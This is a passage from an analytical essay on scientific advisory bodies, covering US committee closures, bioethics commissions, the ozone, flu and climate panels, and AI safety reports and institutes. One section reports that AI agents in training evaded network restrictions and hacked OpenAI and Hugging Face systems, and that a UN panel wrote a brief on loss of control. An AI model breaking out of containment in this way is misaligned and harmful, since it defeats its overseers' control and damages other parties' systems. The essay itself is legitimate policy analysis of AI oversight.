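Many of the remaining committees met less often. Those that advise the FDA on drugs and other products had 41 meeting days in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Abrams counted a joint meeting once for each committee that took part, so the number of calendar days may have been lower in both years. The FDA began asking for less advice long before Trump returned to office. It consulted its committees on 55% of new drug approvals in 2010 and 6% in 2021.

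*Nature* found that the number of committee meetings open to the public across the health department fell from an average of 255 a year to 91. At NASA, which closed six of its 11 committees, meetings fell from 35 to 10.

In some cases one-off groups took over from standing bodies. By February 2026 the FDA had held six "expert panels" that didn't follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that requires open meetings and balanced membership. At the panel on hormone treatment for menopause, the public couldn't testify and the agency recorded no conflicts of interest. The FDA then removed most of the prominent warnings from these drugs. The energy secretary privately chose five researchers to review climate change, all of whom doubted the scientific consensus on it. In January 2026 a court ruled that his department had broken the 1972 law.

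A minister who wants a particular answer will find it easier to appoint five people who already believe it than to persuade an established committee. Still, many temporary groups, including the Warnock Committee, were not a way around the rules.

### The National Science Board

None of the counts includes the most prominent dismissal, that of the National Science Board. Congress created the board in 1950 to guide the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research. The board has its own statute and doesn't come under the 1972 act, as AAU's *National Science Board Dismissals Call Attention to Broader Issue* points out, and it still exists in law. On 24 April 2026 all 22 members were told by email that their positions were "terminated, effective immediately", according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026). Some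 accounts say 25 members, the usual number of seats.

Members served staggered six-year terms, which were supposed to prevent a complete turnover. Staggering prevents this only if the president lets members finish their terms.

The White House at first gave no reason for the National Science Board firings. Within days it cited *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that limits the powers of officials whom the Senate hasn't confirmed (Taylor, 2026, *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows*). Congress had stopped requiring Senate confirmation for the board's members in 2011. Julia Phillips, one of those dismissed, said the board knew about the ruling and had taken care to present its positions as recommendations.

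The legal worry may be genuine, because the board can approve major grants. But in *Arthrex* the court dealt with the problem by letting a confirmed official review the decisions of unconfirmed patent judges. A similar change could have fixed the problem without emptying the board. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said the administration should have worked with Congress, and noted that Trump had appointed a third of the members. Months later the Union of Concerned Scientists had seen no sign of a new board.

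### Were the committees redundant?

The White House says the closed committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". A spokesman, Kush Desai, told *Nature* that a glut of taxpayer-funded committees had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Some of these committees were doing very little. The FDA's arthritis committee had rarely met in recent years, and the committee on long COVID, created in 2023, had never met when Trump ended it. Carrie Wolinetz, a former official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) who criticises the cuts, agrees that governments should review committees regularly because some become "vestiges". Merging committees can also make sense. The Energy Department replaced six specialist committees with one, though a former member of one of the six doubts that a general committee can know enough about each field.

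Cost is a weaker argument for closing committees. A committee of fruit and vegetable growers and sellers cost $81,000 in its last full year, mostly for travel, and one member said it would have been willing to meet online. Some committees pay members about $200 per meeting day, and others only cover their expenses. David Michaels, a former head of the workplace safety agency, called the advice "virtually free" by the standards of government spending.

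Redundancy is harder to judge because the White House hasn't explained most of its choices. The best evidence comes from the agencies that received the advice, which had recommended keeping roughly 50 of the closed committees, almost a third. One was a 58-year-old council on American schools abroad, and the State Department said it knew of no other group that could replace it. Agency officials are the people most likely to know whether a committee helped them, though they may defend it out of habit. For the other two-thirds, the administration's case is at least plausible.

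Former members describe losses, although they are not neutral. The government's committee on infections in hospitals had made 540 recommendations since 1991, and 90% of them went into official guidelines. Hilary Babcock, who served on it, says hospitals now have only interim guidance on *Candida auris*, a dangerous drug-resistant fungus. Christoph Buettner, who chaired an NIH committee that reviewed grant applications and now leads one of the committee's replacements, thinks the new system saves little and produces worse reviews. Nobody has yet measured the effect on infections or the quality of research.

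### Which protections held

Being established by statute kept many bodies legally in existence but did not keep them working. Congress created more than 580 of the federal committees, and agencies can't close many of them on their own. The FDA, for example, wants to end its risk communication committee but needs Congress to agree, so it lists the committee as "administratively inactive". The National Science Board still exists under its statute but has no members.

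A basis in statute still has some value. A future president could refill an empty statutory board by appointing new members, but reviving a closed committee means going through the 1972 act's procedure for creating one. Glen Staszewski, a law professor at Michigan State University, told Bloomberg Law that this would take "lots of time and effort". Opponents can also go to court to enforce a statute, as the cases over the vaccine committee and the climate review showed.

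Nearly all the committees in 2025 answered to the executive branch, so that year provides little evidence on whether control by both parties helps a body survive. The record elsewhere is mixed. The German parliament's office has lasted under a rule that all parties must agree on its topics, but the US Office of Technology Assessment closed despite having an evenly split board. Such a board can stop one party from controlling a body's work, but an ordinary majority still sets the budget.

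Separate funding didn't save the National Science Board. The White House had already proposed cutting its budget from $5 million to $3 million. Advisers who could work without government money did better. After the Commerce Department closed the Census Bureau's scientific committee, its members set up an independent version and published their recommendations. Autism researchers also formed a group outside government. These groups can keep advising as long as their members are willing, but no agency has to give them information or read what they write.

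A body with several sponsors seems the hardest to stop with a single decision. When critics said NASA had lost its advisers, the agency's science chief, Nicola Fox, pointed to the National Academies, which also advise other agencies and Congress. But the Academies' main advice to NASA comes in surveys once a decade, while the committees that were closed had met several times a year.

### One commission after another

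A government can also set up a series of temporary commissions on the same subject. The United States did this for bioethics between 1974 and 2017, and the results depended a good deal on the gaps between commissions.

| Body | When it worked | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects | 1974–78 | Rules for research on fetuses, prisoners and children; basic ethical principles for human research |
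| Ethics Advisory Board | 1978–80 | Conditions for federal funding of research on IVF |
| President's Commission on ethical problems in medicine | 1980–83 | A legal definition of death; guidance on ending life support |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | 1988–89 | No reports |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission | 1996–2001 | Advice on cloning and stem cells |
| President's Council on Bioethics | 2002–09 | Reports on cloning and human enhancement |
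| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | 2010–17 | Reports on synthetic biology and on unethical US experiments in Guatemala |

The National Commission worked quickly. It published its first report, on fetal research, in May 1975, and the health department turned the recommendations into regulations by July. Officials had caused an uproar by proposing similar rules before the commission existed, but this time people on all sides approved. The law required the department to accept the commission's advice or publish its reasons for refusing. After the commission disbanded, the department began to ignore this requirement, and it never finished the rules on research in mental institutions.

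The Ethics Advisory Board was supposed to be permanent. Under federal regulations, it had to review any research on human IVF before the government could fund it. Then Congress created the President's Commission, and policymakers confused the purposes of the two bodies. The department closed the board in 1980 but left the regulation in place, so nobody could give the required review. This in effect banned federal funding for the research, though nobody had voted for a ban. The NIH estimated that scientists held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987 because they knew the government couldn't fund them.

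The President's Commission had more lasting success. States across the country changed their laws to follow its definition of death. Its report on life support, a topic it chose itself, was probably its most influential. The commission also prompted the NIH's committee on genetic engineering to start examining the ethics of gene therapy. That committee continued under a new name until the health department closed it in June 2025.

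The next attempt failed almost completely. In May 1985 Congress created the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee under a board of 12 members of Congress, split equally between the parties and chambers. Appointing the board took nearly a year, and the board then took about two and a half years to appoint the committee. The committee first met in September 1988, less than a week before it was due to expire. It got an extension and met again in February 1989. Soon afterwards the senators on the board deadlocked over a chairman because they disagreed about abortion. Congress made the committee's money conditional on filling every place, and the committee expired in September 1989.

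The United States had no working national bioethics commission for most of the time between March 1983 and October 1996. When the NIH needed advice on transplanting fetal tissue in 1988, the health department had to assemble a special 21-member panel. The panel met three times and voted 17 to 4 to allow federal funding with safeguards. The health secretary kept the funding ban anyway, and it lasted until President Clinton lifted it in January 1993.

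From 1996 onwards, each commission belonged to a particular president and ended within nine months of his successor taking office. George W. Bush and Barack Obama each replaced the commission they had inherited with a new one, but Trump, in his first term, and Biden did not appoint one. A president is more likely to listen to people he has chosen, and Obama's commission could work quickly. He asked it about synthetic biology in May 2010 and had a report by December, although its members first met in July. But a series like this continues only if each new president wants another commission.

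### What Congress's review said about permanence

In 1992 three senators asked the Office of Technology Assessment what a new bioethics body should look like. The office favoured a standing body for reviewing controversial research, because a single proposal can raise a new problem without warning. It thought a fixed-term commission would be enough for broad topics such as euthanasia or genetic privacy.

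It ranked single-topic panels last. Each one needs new money and staff, its members have to learn to work together, and any credibility it earns disappears when it ends. Alexander Capron, who had directed the President's Commission, thought the commission's later reports were better than its early ones because its members had learned to work together.

The review found little support for a permanent commission covering all of bioethics. People worried that it would become "a self-perpetuating body in search of a mission". These conclusions rest mostly on interviews and a one-day workshop, many of whose participants had served on such bodies, so they are informed opinion rather than a test of the different forms. Two years later, Congress stopped funding the office that wrote the review.

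### The French ethics committee

France chose a standing body, the option that the Americans distrusted. President Mitterrand created the National Consultative Ethics Committee in February 1983, a month before the US President's Commission expired. The committee gave its first opinion in May 1984, on the use of tissue from dead embryos and fetuses. In the United States, the special panel of 1988 addressed that question.

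The committee has since served under five presidents and issued more than 140 opinions. It has had a statutory basis since 1994. The French president names the chair and a few members from the main philosophical and religious traditions, while ministers, parliament, senior courts and research institutions choose most of the others. A new president therefore can't easily take control of it.

This doesn't show that the French got better advice. The 1993 US review found that foreign commissions had much smaller staffs than American ones and mostly met in private. The French committee also has a regular purpose, because parliament requires itself to re-examine the country's bioethics laws every few years. Parliament rewrote them in 2004, 2011 and 2021, and since 2011 the committee has had to organise a public debate before each major reform. The deadline applies to the law, so the committee gains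 work when a review is due.

### Sunset dates

Many governments set end dates for their advisory bodies. Under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, most federal advisory committees end after two years unless somebody renews them. On 29 September 2025, President Trump renewed nearly two dozen committees that presidents had created. With an end date, a government has to consider whether it still needs a body, and closing a useless one is less awkward.

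The weakness of the American system is that the officials who receive a body's advice, or their political superiors, also decide whether the body continues. An independent reviewer, such as a national audit office, could check who had used the body's reports and whether anyone else was doing the same work. If the review were published long before the sunset date, ministers could still close a body that had done well, but they would have to explain why.

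A sunset date also lets opponents close a body without winning a vote, by delaying its renewal until time runs out. More frequent dates give them more chances to do this. Suppose a body has a 90% chance of surviving each renewal. With a renewal every two years, its chance of lasting beyond ten years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With one every five years, it is 0.9², or 81%. The 90% is invented, and a body that had just passed a careful review might have a better chance.

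Governments can reduce this risk by letting a body continue unless the legislature votes to end it after the review. But weak committees may survive because nobody bothers to hold the vote. As a useful compromise, Germany applies the five-year deadline to the contractor that runs its parliamentary technology office, not to the office itself.

Counting a body's term from its first meeting would also help. The Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee had no members for more than three of its four years. President Trump's science council spent more than half of its term without outside members. An opponent who controls appointments can leave a body's seats empty until its term ends, and a reviewer would then have no work to judge.

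## Which bodies have kept pace with a fast-moving technology

An advisory body can survive for decades and still fall behind the technology it studies. A body keeps pace if it gives decision-makers advice before they decide, they use that advice, and the body revises it before changes in the technology make it misleading.

The second check is much harder to pass for some subjects than for others. Four years between reports may be fine for refrigerator coolants but far too long for chatbots. The third check depends partly on politics, so a body can fail it through no fault of its own. It still belongs on the list because reports don't help a government keep up if nobody uses them, even when they arrive on time.

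### Gene research rules that loosened with the evidence

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that altered viruses might cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to put off the riskiest experiments. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, to appoint permanent advisers. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October, according to NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*.

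NIH issued its first rules in June 1976, 20 months later. That was slow, but many scientists had held off on experiments in the meantime, so the rules came before most of the work they were meant to cover. Britain's embryo researchers did something similar while they waited for a law. Advisers can keep pace with a technology much more easily when the people developing it agree to wait.

The 1976 rules banned some experiments and confined others to specially sealed laboratories. The feared harms didn't appear, and from 1978 NIH relaxed the rules in stages with the committee's advice.

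A timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) shows that the committee then turned to gene therapy. It formed a working group in 1984, and a year later the group published a list of points for researchers to address. An American researcher had already tried gene therapy on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980. He had misled regulators, and NIH later barred him from its funding. The guidance came after his attempt but five years before the first approved treatment of a child, in 1990.

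The committee was less successful at getting data it had a right to. After Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, investigators found that researchers running similar trials had promptly told NIH about only 39 of 691 serious medical problems, although the rules required them to report them all. The committee had also lost its power to approve trials, which passed to the FDA in 1997. After Gelsinger's death, NIH moved the committee's review earlier so that local boards would have its advice before they decided.

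The committee was early again with CRISPR, a gene-editing method that researchers first described in 2012. It reviewed and backed the first proposed US trial in June 2016, and doctors treated the first patients in 2019.

Most gene therapy trials had become fairly routine by this time, and in 2016 NIH limited the committee's reviews to unusual ones. NIH estimated that about 20% of proposed trials had gone through public review before the change. Only 1% met the new criteria, according to NIH (2019). In April 2019 NIH ended the reviews, renamed the committee and broadened its subject to emerging biotechnology.

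Cargill (2026) describes growing pressure to reduce oversight as researchers gained experience, in *Balancing Progress and Precautions with Emerging Biotechnologies*. Hammond (2020) takes a darker view in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, writing that NIH had abolished the highest level of national review and hardly anyone outside science noticed. The 1% figure only partly supports NIH, because NIH had written the narrower criteria itself.

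The committee's remit changed more slowly than its rules. According to Morgan, in *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role*, new DNA techniques outpaced the original charter while other agencies were moving to regulate the experiments. Still, the committee did well overall on all three checks. NIH made the committee's rules a condition of its grants, so most university scientists had to follow them, though private companies could choose whether to do so.

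### Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 6 requires governments to reassess those limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. One of these panels studies whether industry can replace the chemicals and at what cost.

In 1987 governments agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The first technology assessment, in 1989, found that industry could replace nearly all of them by 2000, and in June 1990 governments agreed to do so. In November 1992, after a second round of assessments, they brought the deadline forward to 1996 for richer countries. Both times, governments acted within about a year of the assessments.

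The panel has committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration and fire-fighting. It reports every year and answers governments' questions between the big assessments, so it revises its advice far more often than the treaty requires.

Many of its experts have worked for companies that made or used the chemicals, so they knew which substitutes were working in their own factories before anyone published the results. Relying on industry experts would normally carry a serious risk of capture, but industry's interests were split. Replacing CFCs threatened their producers' business but opened a market for anyone with a good substitute. An engineer who exaggerated the difficulties could probably expect a competitor to contradict him.

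The panel's record on HFCs, a popular family of substitutes, is less clear-cut. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they strongly warm the climate. The panel and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a joint report on this in 2005. Governments didn't agree to cut HFCs under the treaty until 2016, but that long delay wasn't a failure by the panel to keep pace, since its advice had been available for 11 years.

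### Choosing the influenza vaccine

Influenza viruses change so quickly that a vaccine that matched last winter's virus may not match next winter's. The WHO convenes experts each February to recommend vaccine strains for the northern hemisphere's next winter, and each September for the southern hemisphere's. Manufacturers need about six months to make the doses, so the experts can't wait for better evidence.

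The WHO group that recommends strains for flu vaccines doesn't have to wait for journals. Laboratories in more than 100 countries test samples all year and send important viruses to a few reference centres, which share their results with the group. National regulators make the formal decision but nearly always follow the WHO's advice. In March 2025 the FDA cancelled the meeting at which its own advisers usually discuss the strains, and then chose the ones the WHO had recommended.

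The system has failed at times. Within weeks of the February 2014 meeting, laboratories began to find a changed form of H3N2, the type of influenza behind many of the worst winters. The changed form became the main virus in the US the following winter, and the vaccine reduced people's risk of needing a doctor for influenza by only about 19%. The WHO changed its recommendation in September, in time for the southern hemisphere but after northern manufacturers had made their doses.

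In 2019 the WHO postponed its choice of H3N2 strain for the flu vaccine by a month to collect more data, which left manufacturers with less time to produce it. Faster advisers couldn't have solved this problem, because the delay came from manufacturing.

The WHO's experts also have an easier job than most advisers. They answer the same narrow question twice a year, and by the end of the winter everyone can see how good the answer was.

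### The climate panel's long cycle

The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each round of reports, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, and outside scientists also need time to check the drafts. For the first volume of the round that ended in 2023, the authors cited more than 14,000 studies and dealt with over 78,000 review comments.

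All this work helps the reports gain acceptance, because a government that has approved a summary line by line can't easily dismiss it later. The 2013 and 2014 reports gave negotiators shared evidence for the Paris Agreement of 2015. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, approval has become harder to get as climate change has become more political. The cycle may therefore not get any shorter.

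A gap of six or seven years between IPCC reports is tolerable for the basic physics, where a new study rarely overturns the main conclusions, but the sections on technology go out of date faster. The IPCC published its volumes on cutting emissions in 2014 and 2022, and the unit cost of solar energy fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2019. A minister who relied on the 2014 volume in 2020 would have had a badly outdated idea of the cost of solar power.

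The IPCC can write special reports between the main ones, but these aren't quick either. In December 2015, governments asked for one on 1.5°C of warming, and it came out in October 2018.

### The International AI Safety Report

AI changes faster than solar panels, and experts working on the International AI Safety Report found that even a yearly edition was too slow. Thirty countries agreed to the project at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the British government asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

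By the autumn, parts of that edition were already out of date. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) described the changes in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In January, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were a recent development with uncertain effects. By October, millions of people used them every day, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. In January, the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that would take a person about 40 minutes. By August, they did so on tasks that would take a person over two hours.

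The team responded by publishing short interim updates on whatever had changed most. In the first update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that significant changes could happen within months or even weeks (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). That update came out on 15 October 2025, and a second, on technical safeguards, followed on 25 November, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025). The next full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

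The waits between these publications were about 37, 6 and 10 weeks, with the longest coming just as reasoning models were spreading. If the team had spaced the same three publications evenly, the longest wait would have been about 18 weeks. But it decided it needed updates only after falling behind, and a team that publishes when something important happens can't be expected to keep a regular schedule.

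The updates were possible partly because no government has to approve the text. Representatives of 30 countries and three international organisations give technical feedback, and the chair has final responsibility. The updates also left out subjects that hadn't changed much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the whole report was narrowed to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly to avoid overlapping with the United Nations (UN) panel.

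Singapore's government has adopted a yearly schedule for a narrower task, listing research priorities in AI safety. Researchers agreed on the first list after a meeting in April 2025 and revised it after another in May 2026, adding more on AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is meant to guide research funding, and yearly updates are probably frequent enough for that, since research programmes usually last longer than a year.

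Bengio's team does less well on the third check. It times the main editions of the report for international summits, so ministers and officials probably see them. But summits don't pass laws, and it is hard to name a decision that the report changed. The report also has no permanent secretariat. The UK agreed to provide one only until somebody found a suitable long-term replacement.

### The UN panel's first year

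The UN started with a one-off consultation, in which an advisory body set up in 2023 spent nearly a year on international AI policy and recommended a permanent scientific panel (Minkara, 2026). The United Nations' *FAQ* calls the new panel a "standing" mechanism, in contrast to its temporary predecessor.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the panel |
| 25 September to 31 October 2025 | More than 2,600 people apply |
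| 12 February 2026 | The 40 members begin three-year terms |
| 3 March 2026 | First meeting |
| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary report |
| 21 September 2026 | First brief, on a security incident |
| May 2027 | Next annual report due |

Start-up took 189 days, and the members then took 120 days to publish something. Six months is reasonable for a body that needed the consent of nearly 200 governments, and the UN shouldn't have to repeat the process every year. But all 40 members' terms end on the same day in February 2029, so the UN could have to repeat much of it then unless it chooses the next members early or reappoints some of the present ones.

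The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report just in time, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The members used some very recent evidence, including data on AI companies from 28 May, along with older studies such as a 2023 experiment on AI and office work. They warned that any snapshot of the field "requires a commitment to revision" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

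The panel's members soon had a chance to respond to news. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident was public by 21 July, the date of the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The panel published its brief two months later, on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

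The panel can choose its own topics, so no government had to ask for the brief. The UN didn't have to approve it either, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The panel's members relied on the two companies' disclosures, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. They concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones, but they didn't estimate how likely a serious loss of control was.

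The speed somewhat weakened quality control. Briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, the Council on Foreign Relations points out, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version". It promised to post corrected versions on the same page and list the earlier ones, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. That seems a sensible way to publish early, because readers know the text is unedited, but officials may quote the first version and never look at the corrected one.

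Australia's one-off review of a different OpenAI breach was about as quick as the standing UN panel's brief, and it made recommendations. The UN panel isn't allowed to do that, so its brief only describes options that governments might borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other risky industries.

Its second brief, on how countries can build their own AI expertise, was out by 20 November, the date of UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Publishing two briefs and a report within nine months of the first meeting is a good pace for a new international body.

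Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the July report for describing AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". An influential 2019 OECD definition mentioned objectives that humans set, but the panel's leaves out both the objectives and the people. He fears that governments will copy the wording and overlook who is responsible.

Salvaggio concedes that elsewhere in the report the panel traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, so "erases" seems too strong. But he is right that definitions spread. Of the four he compares, the later ones reuse much of the earlier wording. The panel can at least change its definition in 2027.

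The panel's independence is also in dispute. Four days after the first brief, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

There is little sign so far that governments have used the panel's work to make decisions. The Geneva meeting was a discussion forum with no binding results, and its chairs write a summary that governments don't negotiate, which reduces its political weight, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. But the panel is less than a year old, so it would be unfair to expect laws already.

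### Institutes that test the models themselves

The UK's AI Security Institute does its own research, whereas the UN panel and Bengio's team mostly summarise other people's. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the science and technology department and employs engineers and scientists to test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

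The institute sometimes tests models before their release. In 2024 it and its American counterpart examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. They published their findings on 19 November, when the model was four weeks old. The typical medical paper on generative AI describes a model that is more than a year old.

This is about the best any adviser on AI has managed on the first two checks. The third is harder to judge. The British institute began without legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release, so it has worked through voluntary agreements. As a result, a company executive rather than a minister usually decides whether to act on a worrying test result.

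Permanent staff also don't guarantee a stable mandate. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it more towards national security and American competitiveness. Britain also renamed its institute, as part of a similar but milder shift towards security. An institute with excellent engineers can still stop studying a risk because a new minister has told them to work on something else.

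Testing can also support other kinds of advice. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff listed in Bengio and colleagues' first update worked at the British institute. A team of part-time academics could hardly have produced two updates and a full edition in four months without such help.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act comes closest to connecting outside experts directly to a regulator. Its scientific panel of independent experts advises the European Commission's AI Office. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a specific risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert", and the Commission can then investigate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf.

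The Commission's rules of March 2025 provide for a panel of up to 60 experts with renewable two-year terms. Formally, the panel can start work without being asked, see unpublished data and trigger a decision, which no other body discussed here can do.

The panel was slow to start. The act took effect in August 2024, and the Commission was still accepting applications for the panel in September 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so there has been little time to learn how it will treat the panel's alerts. It doesn't have to act on them, and if it regularly sets them aside without saying why, the panel will have little more influence than any other committee.

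### How the cases compare

These ratings are judgements, and the ones for AI rest on three years of evidence at most.

| Body | Advice before the decision? | Revised in time? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gene research committee | Mostly, with help from a voluntary pause | Yes, though its remit lagged | Yes, as a condition of NIH grants |
| Montreal Protocol technology panel | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slowly on HFCs |
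| WHO influenza experts | Yes | Usually, but not in 2014 | Nearly always |
| IPCC | Yes for the Paris Agreement | Yes on physics, no on solar costs | Yes, within political limits |
| International AI Safety Report | In time for summits | Better since the 2025 updates | Unclear |
| UN panel on AI | Five days before the Geneva meeting | Promising so far | Little evidence yet |
| UK AI Security Institute | Sometimes before a model's release | Yes, for the models it tests | Mostly up to the companies |
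| EU scientific panel | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

The older bodies do better, surely in part because of survivorship bias. They also had narrower questions, and "Which strains?" is easier to answer on time than "What are the opportunities and risks of AI?"

### What the successes share

The WHO's experts and the ozone panel both have fixed revision dates, so nobody has to persuade others that an update is needed. But the gene research committee did well without a schedule, revising its rules as evidence came in, and the IPCC has a regular cycle and still fell behind on solar costs. A fixed date seems to help only if the interval suits the subject, and Bengio's team learned within nine months that a year was too long for AI.

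**The power to start work unasked** let the UN panel respond to the OpenAI incident without waiting for 193 governments to agree on a request. It matters most when the technology produces surprises. The WHO's experts hardly need it because they know their next question years ahead, and the ozone panel mostly answers questions from governments. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution had this power for 40 years, but ministers did not respond to some of its reports.

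**Access to unpublished data** has the strongest record of helping expert bodies keep pace. The WHO's experts see laboratory results within weeks, the ozone panel's engineers knew what worked in their factories, and the gene research committee read plans for trials before they began. Gelsinger's death is the counterexample, and it shows that a right to data does little good if nobody checks that the data arrive. In AI, such access also carries a risk of conflicts of interest, because companies keep the newest information to themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that insisting on peer-reviewed research rules that information out. UNU (2025), a research arm of the UN, recommends drawing on private companies' knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest, which is good advice but very difficult to follow.

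The last feature is **a permanent staff with changing specialists**. Slow bodies, including the US Office of Technology Assessment, also had this feature, so it probably allows a body to work quickly but does little to make it quick.

None of the four explains why the older bodies pass the third check so much more easily than the AI ones, but it may be because someone needed their advice to make a decision. Vaccine makers can't start production until they know which strains to use. The Montreal Protocol obliged governments to reassess their limits, and NIH needed rules before it could comfortably fund the experiments. Most of the AI bodies report to meetings where no one has to decide anything.

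California's working group is the hardest case to explain with the four features. It had no revision dates, no power to choose its subject, no special access to company data and no permanent staff of its own. It still influenced a law within about a year of its creation, and the governor needed grounds for signing one.
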